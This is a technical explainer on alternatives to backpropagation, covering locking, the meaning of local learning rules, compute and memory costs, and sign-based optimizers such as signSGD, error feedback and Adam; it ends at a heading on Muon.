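# Can local, layer-wise learning rules replace backpropagation?

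## How backpropagation works and what it requires

Backpropagation is the procedure used to train almost every modern neural network, from image classifiers to large language models. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and then works backward from the last layer to the first, calculating how much each adjustable number contributed to that error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986) and noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of it.

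Networks have changed a great deal since then, and the way of training them much less. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, sorted 32 pairings of network type and learning rule. Half of them used gradients of a single global objective, and the largest systems anyone has demonstrated still rely mostly on backpropagation or a close relative. (The 32 are a chosen set, so the half says little about how common each method is in the literature.)

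People look for alternatives to backpropagation for two reasons. The first is biological, as Rumelhart and colleagues already conceded that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". The second is an engineering problem: each layer has to wait for the others and keep its activations in memory until the backward pass reaches it. A local learning rule, under which each layer changes using little more than what passes through it, would reduce this waiting and storage. The information such a rule would lack is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

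### A network with two weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The weights are adjustable and store what the network learns. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The loss is a single number measuring how far the network's final output is from the desired one. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

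Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent takes such a step after each example or small random batch, rather than after the whole dataset. A constant called the learning rate scales each step.

Now take two layers with one weight each and no nonlinear function. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 2, and the target (the desired output) is 2. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target; the half is included for convenience, to cancel a factor of two later.

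In the forward pass, the first layer produces 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second produces 2 × 0.5 = 1. The loss is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is output minus target, 1 − 2 = −1. This is the output error, and its minus sign means that a higher output would lower the loss. The second weight multiplies an activation of 0.5, so its gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The second weight is 2, so a small rise in the hidden activation raises the output by twice as much, and the error passed back to the hidden layer is 2 × −1 = −2. The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its gradient is −2 × 1 = −2.

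We can check this by changing the first weight and recomputing the loss. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the output to 1.02 and the loss to 0.4802, a fall of 0.0198, close to the 0.02 predicted from the gradient. A full step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the first weight to 0.7 and the second to 2.05. This raises the output to 1.435 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to about 0.16.

Nudging each weight in this way would give every gradient, but it would take a separate forward run per weight, and large networks have billions of weights. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one backward pass.

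### The general rule and its six requirements

For a network of any depth, write aₗ for the activations of layer l, Wₗ for its weights, zₗ for the weighted sums before the nonlinear function σ, and δₗ for the error at that layer. With the usual pairings of loss and output function, the error at the last layer is simply output minus target. Every earlier error follows from the one above it, and the gradient follows from the error:

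δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₗ)

gradient for Wₗ = δₗ aₗ₋₁ᵀ

The raised T marks a transpose, which for a weight matrix means using the same weights in the opposite direction. σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the small example every slope is 1, so the first line reduces to 2 × −1. *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (Kapš, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) gives the rule in this form. Other authors flip the sign of the error and add the step instead of subtracting it.

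Those two lines, together with the descent step, contain six requirements, and researchers have tried to do without each of them.

Backpropagation requires the exact value of each gradient, both its size and its sign. In the example, the first weight moves four times as far as the second because its gradient is −2 and the second's is −0.5.

Backpropagation also requires weights precise enough to record small changes. A weight that can only be +1 or −1 cannot change by 0.05. How much precision is needed has to be found by experiment, and "full precision" is already a loose term. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) reports training language models with a mixture of number formats, including a 16-bit one, with no loss of performance from the mixture.

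Backpropagation also has to send errors back through the transpose of each forward weight matrix, which requires exact copies of the forward weights. This requirement is called weight transport. A conventional chip can read the same stored matrix for both passes, but a brain has no obvious equivalent. Whittington and Bogacz, in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, note that two-way connections between neurons are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but not always present, and that their strengths would still have to match. Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2016), in *Learning in the Machine*, add that the match has to hold as the forward weights change throughout learning.

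The rule for layer l uses δₗ₊₁, which is not available until the backward pass has finished with the layers above, and aₗ₋₁ and zₗ, which come from the forward pass. So the update for layer l can't be computed until then, and the machine has to keep aₗ₋₁ and zₗ in memory in the meantime.

The whole network has one objective. The first weight in the example has no target of its own, so training adjusts it only to reduce a loss two layers away.

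Finally, there has to be a backward pass at all, a stage in which signals run from output to input.

These requirements can be relaxed separately. Rounding every gradient to its sign, or every weight to a single bit, makes the gradient coarser, but errors still travel down through all the layers in the usual order. Giving each layer its own loss cuts the path errors take between layers, even if the arithmetic within each layer stays as precise as before. Both changes get described as simplifying backpropagation, so they are easy to confuse, but only cutting the path could make a layer's training independent of the layers above it.

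### Three kinds of locking

The waiting deserves more exact terms. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, distinguished three forms of it:

- Forward locking: a layer cannot process its input until the layers before it have run.
- Update locking: a layer cannot change its weights until the layers that depend on it have run forward.
- Backward locking: a layer cannot change its weights until the layers that depend on it have run both forward and backward.

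Backpropagation has all three kinds of locking. In the two-weight network, the second layer cannot compute its output until it receives 0.5 from the first (forward locking). The output error of −1 cannot be calculated until the second layer has produced its output of 1 (update locking). The first weight cannot be updated until the second layer has converted that −1 into −2 (backward locking). The delay hardly matters for a small network on one chip, but it matters more when the layers are on separate machines, some of which then stand idle.

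A method can remove one kind of locking and keep another. REINFORCE, an old reinforcement-learning method, broadcasts a single reward to every unit, so no layer needs a backward computation from its neighbour. But the reward only exists once the network has produced an output, so update locking remains. Target propagation sends desired activations down the network in place of gradients. Jaderberg and colleagues count it as locked in both senses because it has to generate these activations one layer after another. They proposed attaching small helper models that immediately predict a layer's gradient. Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, compared this with several schemes that replace the true error with an approximate one, and concluded that only the predicted gradients let a layer update without waiting.

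Usage has since changed. *Learning without feedback* (Frenkel, Lefebvre and Bol, 2019) and *FFR* (2026), a paper on backpropagation-free regression, both use "update locking" for the wait until the forward and backward passes are complete, which is backward locking in the original scheme. A claim to have "solved update locking" can therefore mean two different things, depending on whether the layer still needs the network's output to update.

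### What counts as local

"Local" is a more ambiguous term than "locked". Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their weight update "can easily be implemented by local computations in parallel hardware", yet backpropagation is now the textbook example of a non-local method. Both descriptions are defensible. Once the error of −2 is present at the first layer, multiplying it by the input of 1 is fully local, but computing that error is not, because it requires the second weight, the network's output and the target.

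*A Theory of Local Learning* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2015) addresses this by requiring each learning rule to specify which variables count as local and what function combines them into a weight change. Backpropagation is then a local rule if and only if the backpropagated error is one of the local variables. In a later analysis, Baldi and colleagues explained that, for a unit deep inside a fully connected network, this error depends on the target, the output, every weight in the layers above, and the slope of the activation function of every unit above.

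For judging replacements, a sensible definition of a local learning rule is one that updates a layer using only what is available at that layer, plus at most a label or a broadcast signal. This is looser than a neuroscientist might want, because it permits ordinary gradients inside a layer or a small block, as long as none arrive from the layers above it. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of local rules for networks that communicate in spikes, takes a similarly broad view. It accepts information at the level of the synapse, the neuron or the layer, and treats locality as a constraint on algorithms, without a strict claim to biological realism.

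Within that definition there are three grades, which differ in what reaches the layer from outside.

The loosest grade of locality is local given a broadcast error, in which every layer receives the same output error directly, not through the layers in between. In direct feedback alignment, for example, each layer multiplies this error by its own fixed random matrix. The first layer of the example would receive −1 times a fixed random number, whereas backpropagation would give it −2. This method avoids weight transport and backward locking, but as Kapš and colleagues point out, the hidden layers must still wait for the forward pass to finish because the output error can't be computed until then.

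A stricter grade of locality is local given the label. The label is known before the forward pass begins, so a layer can update as soon as it has run. Frenkel and colleagues' direct random target projection does this by using the label where direct feedback alignment uses the error. In the example, the first layer would receive the target, 2, multiplied by a fixed random number, whether the network had answered 1, 2 or 10. The signal therefore carries the right answer but no information about how far off the network is.

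The strictest local rules are fully unsupervised, using neither errors nor labels. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) defines its version as updating all the weights that form representations without label-derived errors or gradients that cross between layers. The classic example is Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Oja's rule adds a term that keeps the weight from growing without limit. Both rules are short polynomials in the two activities and the weight. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) uses this shared form by generating candidate terms and learning a coefficient for each.

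Hebb's rule also shows that rules at this grade lack information about the target. Applied to the first weight of the example, it gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. It still gives 0.5 if the target changes from 2 to −2, whereas the backpropagated gradient changes from −2 to 6. Baldi and Sadowski made the general argument that the best deep weights depend on the targets, so a stack of layers cannot, in general, find them if no target information reaches the deep layers, even if the top layer has its targets. The argument is sound for the optimum of the output loss, but it does not show that features learned this way are useless. Baldi and Sadowski themselves say that such stacks can learn interesting representations.

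They also treat "local" and "unsupervised" as separate properties. A rule that uses labels is still local if the label is present where the update happens, and a rule can be non-local without any labels if it uses activity from far away in the network.

### What it costs

Almost all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. For an ordinary linear layer, *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) counts one matrix product in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the error passed to the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and a training step takes about three times as much as running the network.

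The research group Epoch AI derived the same ratio and then measured it with a profiler. The ratio is one to one for the first layer, because there is no layer below it to pass an error to. In the toy network, for example, the backward pass takes two multiplications through the second layer and one through the first. With very small batches, the ratio can approach three to one because the weight update is no longer negligible. For deep networks with large batches, it is close to two to one, though Epoch AI warns that its profiler miscounted some operations.

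This accounting limits how much arithmetic a local rule can save. A rule that still multiplies some error-like signal by the layer's input keeps one of the two backward products and drops the other, which saves about a third of the operations. Kapš and colleagues found that direct random target projection used 33% fewer operations than backpropagation on the same networks. But direct feedback alignment, which replaces the same product, saved nothing in the configuration they tested, so one third is only a rough estimate.

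Backpropagation also requires memory, because the backward pass needs the activations that the machine stored for every layer during the forward pass. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) notes that this storage grows linearly with depth. Ahmed and Oyallon point out that it also grows with the batch size and, in language models, with the length of the text.

Checkpointing, a well-known technique, reduces the memory that backpropagation needs by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. According to *The Reversible Residual Network* (2017), a network of L equal layers then needs about 2√L units of storage instead of L, so 100 layers need 20 units. This requires one more forward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit of work and a backward pass takes two, the total rises from three units to four, which is the 33% overhead that Ahmed and Oyallon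 quote. They reduced this overhead by recomputing only the most important two-thirds of the components. In a language model of 488 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by at most 2.5% when they chose those components separately for each token.

A layer that updates immediately can then discard its activations, so in principle the memory needed for activations need not grow with the network's depth. In practice, methods that save memory can take longer to train. In tests by Kapš and colleagues, NoProp, which trains each block of a network separately to recover the label from a noisy version of it, used 38% less peak memory than backpropagation but took 48% longer to train.

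## The argument that backpropagation is inefficient, and the reply

Many researchers look at the waiting and storage that backpropagation involves and conclude that there must be a cheaper way to train. The argument usually turns up in pieces. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Backpropagation makes layers wait for one another, stores every layer's activations, and moves a great deal of data.
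2. Networks tolerate crude gradients. They train almost as well when, for instance, the program keeps only the sign of each one.
3. Researchers once trained deep networks one layer at a time.
4. So updates that each layer works out for itself could replace backpropagation. Layers could then train in parallel, and networks could learn online, from each example as it arrives.

The first premise is true. Suppose a network has four equal layers on four machines and handles one batch at a time. Roughly one machine is working at any moment, so each is idle about three-quarters of the time. The machines also exchange a lot of data. If a batch holds 2,048 words and each layer produces 4,096 activations per word, at two bytes each, then about 17 megabytes cross each boundary between machines in the forward pass. The same amount of error data crosses back in the backward pass, and purely local updates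 would eliminate that second transfer.

*Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023), a student-style replication of one local method, adds that storing activations and sending errors back uses power as well as memory. A 2020 article in VentureBeat, a technology news site, attributed long training times to layer-by-layer updating. It suggested that direct feedback alignment, which uses fixed random weights, might cut training time and power use tenfold.

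### What the critics objected to

The best-known critics of backpropagation mostly objected that it was biologically implausible, not that it was inefficient. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but complained that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". People still cite his verdict that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". *Brains and backprop*, a forum post about AI forecasting, describes biological implausibility as neuroscientists' key objection to deep learning since the 1980s.

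Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) lists three grounds for that objection: weight transport, the need for separate forward and backward phases, and the need for a neuron to have information from neurons that are not its neighbours. These bear on backpropagation's efficiency only if the brain is also the better learner, because then a better learning rule must exist. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine that brains learn better and faster than the best AI systems of the time.

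Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 paper, made the most quoted attack on backpropagation. At a conference in September 2017, he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). Other scientists at the conference thought backpropagation still had a core role.

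Hinton's reasons, as Analytics India Magazine reported them, were that the brain probably works differently and that "we clearly don't need all the labeled data". The second reason is about the choice of objective rather than backpropagation, which works with any differentiable objective (one whose slope the program can calculate). Language models, which are trained by backpropagation, now learn most of what they know by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and this needs no human labels.

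The research group Q Labs made a different case in *Noise* (October 2026), which announced a public contest to train language models without a backward pass. *Noise* concedes that backpropagation is efficient while computing power is scarce. Q Labs considers a replacement "inevitable", however, and expects the advantage to disappear as computing power grows, because general methods based on search tend to overtake methods with more built-in structure.

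Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing itself. Its predecessor got a head start from training on human games, but with enough computation AlphaGo Zero overtook it. Q Labs suspects that requiring networks to be differentiable similarly helps at first but becomes restrictive later, because it rules out designs that have no usable slope. In *Dust*, the group's paper on its own search method, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026) add that gradient methods explore a network's possible settings poorly, which they think might explain why networks need so much data.

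AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could learn without human games, but it still trained its network with gradients and backpropagation, so its success is not evidence that a program can do without gradients. A successful search method would not necessarily be local, either. Dust adds noise to activations and measures how the loss changes, so a layer still can't be updated until the network has produced its output.

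### The cheap gradient

The main reply to the inefficiency argument is that backpropagation takes little computation for what it delivers. It is a case of reverse-mode differentiation, which finds the slopes of a calculation by working from its result back to its inputs. When the calculation ends in a single number, such as a loss, finding the slope for every input takes only a small constant multiple of the operations in the calculation itself, and that multiple doesn't depend on the number of inputs. This is called the cheap-gradient principle.

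Suppose one step of the forward pass multiplies two numbers, c = a × b. When the backward pass reaches this step, the program has already computed s, the slope of the loss with respect to c. The slope for a is then s × b, and the slope for b is s × a. This takes two multiplications, plus at most two additions if a and b also affect the loss by other routes. Including the original multiplication, the total is at most five operations, compared with one for the forward pass alone. An addition takes fewer operations to reverse, because the slope passed to each input is just s.

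A forward pass is a long list of such steps, so computing the whole gradient takes a few times as much computation as the forward pass. In a neural network, nearly every multiplication in the forward pass also comes with an addition, which brings the total down to about three times the computation of a forward pass, the same figure we get by counting matrix products.

By comparison, finite differences, the nudging method used to check the small example, need a billion extra forward passes to compute one gradient for a network with a billion weights. If each pass takes a hundredth of a second, a training step takes about 0.03 seconds with backpropagation and about 116 days with finite differences. The gap widens as networks grow, because doubling the number of weights doubles the number of passes finite differences need, while backpropagation still needs about three. So more computing power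 doesn't obviously favour finite differences if people spend it on larger networks.

Nobody seriously proposes training a large network by finite differences. Perturbation methods nudge many weights or activations at once and produce a noisy gradient estimate, so the amount of computation they need depends on how much noise training can tolerate. A local learning rule may not estimate the gradient of the output loss. The cheap-gradient principle implies that backpropagation is very hard to beat at computing an exact gradient, but not that training requires one.

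The principle also covers only arithmetic. Two machines can perform the same number of multiplications while one spends most of its time waiting for data. The first premise of the inefficiency argument is about waiting, storage and data movement, which the reply does not address.

If a training step takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, a rule that eliminated the backward pass without adding other work would cut the arithmetic per step by at most a factor of three. A tenfold saving of the sort VentureBeat mentioned would have to come mostly from less waiting, less data movement or different hardware. Even with the full threefold reduction, a rule that needed four times as many steps to reach the same loss would use more arithmetic in total than backpropagation.

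Al Mubasher and Awad point out that mainstream chips suit large, dense batches of matrix arithmetic, and that sparse local updates arriving at irregular times usually make poor use of them. Backpropagation may owe some of its lead to this fit. Advocates of local rules can fairly object that the comparison is made on hardware that favors backpropagation, but a saving that depends on a chip nobody has built is hard to weigh against a working system.

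### Is the brain's way of learning better?

The other half of the reply concerns the brain and comes from Hinton, who by 2023 had largely reversed the judgement behind his earlier doubts. Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton was impressed by how the technology behind ChatGPT compared with the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton estimated that the technology had between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and he suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do.

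The comparison mixes the effect of the learning method with the effect of the data. GPT-4 had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so some of the difference must be due to the data. But the comparison does count against the assumption that the brain's method must be more efficient, because backpropagation looks very good when measured by knowledge stored per connection.

Hinton went further in a panel discussion published by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT. He said that for fifty years he had expected AI to work better if it became more like the brain, but that he no longer really believed this. He also disputed the claim that people learn from less data, arguing that researchers had been comparing a student, who brings years of learning to any new task, with a network that starts from nothing. He said the student's advantage is much smaller when the comparison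 is with a large language model that has already been trained.

That correction is fair, but it doesn't test backpropagation directly. A language model often picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Training the model to do this with backpropagation took an enormous amount of data. Some other process produced the student's brain, and it is hard to measure what that process required in the same units.

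Hinton conceded in the same discussion that, in his view, digital intelligence trained by backpropagation uses too much energy to have evolved. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), analog hardware, which computes with the physical properties of a particular device, could run on very little power, but backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". Digital machines can also run many identical copies of a model on different data and average their weight changes. Other learning rules could share this advantage, because it comes from having exact copies. Anyone who cares mainly about energy still has a reason to look for an alternative to backpropagation.

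In Universities Canada's undated profile *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says he suspects that the brain doesn't use backpropagation, but he calls the algorithm "very useful for engineering". These views are consistent if an algorithm can be good without being biologically realistic.

The biologically plausible schemes are not obviously more efficient either. In predictive coding, as Quanta Magazine describes it, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusts until the prediction errors are small. The resulting gradients can come very close to those of backpropagation, but the network must go back and forth several times where backpropagation needs one backward pass. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, told the magazine that his group's method, based on attention and a broadcast reward, was two to three times slower than backpropagation. He presented this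 as good news because he believed the method beat every other biologically plausible one.

*How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes MIT research in which randomly connected units, given simple rules for when connections change, organised themselves into a network that learns. This makes it more plausible that a brain could grow its learning circuits without a detailed blueprint. Whether such a network would need fewer computing resources to train is a separate question.

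### A coarse gradient still needs a path

The weakest step in the inefficiency argument is the inference that because crude gradients are enough, local ones are too. Even if networks train well when the program keeps only the sign of each gradient, it doesn't follow that a layer could find that sign by itself.

The two-weight network shows why. With an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 2, and a target of 2, the gradient for the first weight is −2, so the weight should rise. Changing only the second weight, from 2 to −2, makes the output −1 and the output error −3. The error passed back to the hidden layer is then −2 × −3 = 6. Because the input is 1, the first weight's gradient is also 6, so that weight should now fall.

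Rounding both gradients to their signs removes their sizes, 2 and 6, but the signs still depend on the second weight. The first layer's input is 1, its activation is 0.5 and the target is 2 in both cases. A rule that uses only these three numbers has to make the same change both times, so it must change the weight in the wrong direction at least once. Broadcasting the sign of the output error wouldn't help, because the error is negative in both cases.

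This doesn't prove that local learning must fail, because the second weight is learning too. In the altered network its gradient is −3 × 0.5 = −1.5, so it will rise, and if it passes zero, raising the first weight becomes the right change. Upper layers can sometimes adapt to what the lower layers provide. Only experiments can show how well this works with dozens of layers and a difficult task.

The history of layer-wise training is weak evidence that a network can do without backpropagation. Hinton's slide deck *How to do backpropagation in a brain* describes training each layer to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, but presents this as a step that makes backpropagation easy to implement.

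A learning rule can be strictly local at each connection and still depend on a backward path. The models that Whittington and Bogacz reviewed change each connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins, but they also include feedback connections that carry information about the error through the network.

To justify making gradients or weights coarser, researchers have to show how much precision training can lose. Removing the backward path is harder to justify, because they have to explain how a lower layer learns to produce what the layers above can use. They also have to show that the whole network reaches the same loss with fewer total resources, including those used by any helper networks, additional forward passes and extra training steps.

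## Keeping only the sign of the gradient

The crudest gradient that still tells a weight which way to move is a bare sign. Each weight then moves by the same amount:

w ← w − η·sign(g)

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, while sign(g) is +1 if g is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. In the two-weight network, where gradient descent raised the weights by 0.2 and 0.05, a sign update with the same learning rate of 0.1 raises both by 0.1, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. Gradient descent reached 0.16, but one step at a shared learning rate isn't a fair comparison, because the two rules need different learning rates. Sign updates have a more serious problem later in training. Once a weight is closer than η to its best value, one update carries it past that value and the next carries it back, so η has to shrink.

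### From Rprop to one bit per weight

*A Direct Adaptive Method for Faster Backpropagation Learning* (Riedmiller and Braun, 1993) addressed the step-size problem by giving each weight its own step size. Its method, Rprop, checks the sign of each weight's gradient after a full pass through the training data. If the sign is the same as last time, Rprop multiplies that weight's step size by 1.2. If the sign has flipped, the last step probably jumped over a minimum, so Rprop halves the step size and undoes that step.

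Rprop's designers considered the gradient's magnitude a nuisance. Networks at the time mostly used the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds 0.25, so errors tended to shrink as they passed back through each layer, and the layers near the input learned slowly. Because Rprop ignores the magnitude, those layers can learn as fast as the rest. On a task that passes ten patterns through five hidden units, Rprop needed an average of 19 passes through the data, and plain backpropagation needed 121. With twelve patterns and two hidden units, Rprop took 322 passes, while plain backpropagation found no solution within 15,000. These networks were tiny, though, and each update used the whole training set, so the signs contained no sampling noise.

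Two decades later, signs became useful for reducing the data that machines exchange during training. When several machines train copies of one network on different examples, they have to pool their gradients after every batch. For a network with 160 million weights, a gradient takes up 640 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, but only 20 megabytes at one bit. Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, used one-bit gradients to train speech recognition networks. Eight graphics processors trained a 46-million-weight network up to 6.3 times as fast as one. On 20 servers with two processors each, a 160-million-weight network trained ten times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. The method depended on adding each batch's rounding error to the next batch's gradient.

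Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, dropped the correction and let the machines vote. Each of M machines sends the signs of its own gradient to a server, which adds them up and returns only the sign of the total:

w ← w − η·sign(sign(g₁) + … + sign(g_M))

If three of five machines send + for a weight and two send −, the server returns +. Each machine sends one bit per weight and receives one back, instead of 32 bits each way.

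The saving in time is much smaller. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 7 to 15 machines. Communication was often about four times as fast as with a standard library, and training took roughly 25% less time for the same number of passes through the data, with slightly lower test accuracy. Voting also limits the damage from a faulty machine, which can ruin ordinary training by sending an infinite gradient but here has only one vote. The classifier still learned when three of seven machines sent every sign reversed.

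### When the sign is reliable enough

A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Write g for the true gradient of one weight, g̃ for the estimate, and p for the probability that their signs differ. The weight moves η in the right direction with probability 1 − p and η in the wrong direction with probability p, so on average it moves η(1 − 2p) the right way. For every weight to make progress on average, its sign has to be right more often than wrong:

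P[sign(g̃) ≠ sign(g)] < ½

A proof of convergence also requires that the loss has a lower limit and does not curve too sharply, and that the noise has a finite standard deviation σ. Bernstein and colleagues showed that p is then at most σ/|g|, so large enough batches guarantee reliable signs. For small batches, the noise must also be symmetric with a single peak, which keeps p below one half even when the noise is much larger than the gradient. For example, if |g| is a tenth of σ, the sign is right at least 53% of the time.

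Under these assumptions, Bernstein and colleagues proved that signSGD approaches a point where the gradient is zero, though that point need not be the best one. It does so at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent, with a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N examples. They also measured the noise for three randomly chosen weights of an image classifier and found it close to symmetric, with one peak. This is encouraging, but three weights are a small sample.

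The assumption matters because the sign can easily be wrong on average. Suppose a weight's gradient is +4 with probability ¼ and −1 with probability ¾. Its mean is

¼ × 4 + ¾ × (−1) = +0.25

so the weight should fall. But the mean of its sign is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−1) = −0.5

and the weight rises. One example in four has a strong reason to lower the weight, and the other three have a weak reason to raise it. Counting signs gives all four the same say. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, used this case to show that signSGD with a fixed step size can drift away from the minimum.

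Adding more machines to the vote makes a wrong sign more likely. If each machine sees one example, a single machine gets the sign wrong 75% of the time, and a majority vote of three gets it wrong 84% of the time. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign helps because the average reflects their magnitudes. With batches of four examples, the sign of the average is right about 68% of the time.

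Karimireddy and colleagues also constructed a loss with two weights and a sharp crease, on which signSGD fails even with exact gradients. At one point the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). Gradient descent would lower the sum of the two weights, which is needed to minimize the loss. The sign update lowers one weight and raises the other by the same amount, so the sum never changes, whatever the learning rate.

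### Carrying the remainder forward

The repair is the correction that Seide and colleagues had used, now known as error feedback. Before each update, the program adds whatever it failed to apply last time. It then rounds the result to signs, multiplies them by the average magnitude, applies that, and stores the new remainder. With p now standing for the intended change in all d weights, and e for the remainder:

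p = ηg + e

Δ = (average of |p₁|, …, |p_d|) · sign(p)

w ← w − Δ

e ← p − Δ

Suppose that gradient descent would lower two weights by 5 and 1 at every step. Plain signs would lower both equally forever. Error feedback gives the following:

| Step | Intended decrease plus remainder | Decrease applied | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, −2 |
| 2 | 7, −1 | 4, −4 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 | 2, −2 |

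Each step changes both weights by the same magnitude, but steps 2 and 3 together lower them by 10 and 2, exactly as two steps of gradient descent would. The pattern then repeats.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the remainder stays bounded and that, for smooth losses, the method converges at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. With batches of 128, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (a running average of recent gradients) reached 75.4% test accuracy. Using scaled signs lowered accuracy by 2.2 points without feedback and 0.9 points with it. With batches of eight, the gap grew to 36 points without feedback but shrank to 0.6 points with it.

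Error feedback therefore delays the magnitudes rather than discarding them. Each machine still computes its full gradient and stores a remainder for every weight. The method reduces communication between machines, but it is weaker evidence that training can do without magnitudes altogether. The optimizer that most language models use provides better evidence.

### Adam as a damped sign update

Adam is the standard optimizer for language models, usually in a version called AdamW that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For every weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it changes the weight by

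−η · m/√v

(leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). Without the averaging, m is just g and v is g², so the step becomes

−η · g/√(g²) = −η · g/|g| = −η · sign(g)

A gradient of 0.003 and a gradient of 3,000 then produce the same step.

With averaging, Adam still resembles a sign update but takes smaller steps when the gradients disagree. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, showed that if both averages cover the same span of time, the step is

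−η · sign(m)/√(1 + s²/m²)

where s² estimates the variance of recent gradients. If s is zero, the weight takes the full step. If s is three times as large as m, it takes about a third of one. Signum, the momentum version of signSGD, uses sign(m) without this damping.

Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models to find out how much the damping matters. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, later repeated the main setting, with about 160 million weights and 3.2 billion tokens of text (words or pieces of words). They added Lion, a sign-based optimizer that researchers found by automated search in 2023, and their own ZEMA, which scales each sign by how consistently the examples in the current batch support it. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

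| Optimizer | Orvieto and Gower | Dadsetan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adam/AdamW | 21.86 | 22.79 |
| ZEMA | – | 22.18 |
| Signum | 23.23 | 25.25 |
| Lion | – | 29.10 |
| signSGD | 36.78 | – |
| Gradient descent with momentum and clipping | 37.76 | – |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 53.62 | – |

Signum closes 96% of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, or about 91% if gradient descent is run with very large gradients clipped, as practitioners normally do. Adam reached Signum's final result with three-quarters of the training. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models*, a 2024 comparison, had found the two similar. Orvieto and Gower saw a smaller gap between them when they trained on shorter passages, so text length may explain part of the disagreement.

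The poor result for signSGD fits the +4 and −1 example. Averaging gradients before taking the sign works much better than taking the sign of each noisy batch's gradient. Larger batches should help for the same reason. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that both Signum and Lion gained from larger batches when training models with 124 million weights. Lion's result of 29.10 may therefore reflect the batch size as well as the rule.

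One explanation for why sign updates beat ordinary gradients on text is that most words are rare. A weight that matters only for a rare word gets a tiny average gradient, so gradient descent hardly moves it, whereas a sign update moves it as far as any other weight. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses this in a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before. In this model, gradient descent scales poorly with vocabulary size when word frequencies fall off as steeply as they do in real language.

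Adam's remaining advantage seems to need little precision. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rounded the quantity that controls the damping to one of 16 values (four bits) and nearly matched full-precision Adam. Orvieto and Gower found that a fixed constant does not work as well. So language-model training apparently doesn't need most of the information in a gradient's magnitude, but it benefits from a rough measure of how reliable each sign is.

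### Muon, a sign for matrices

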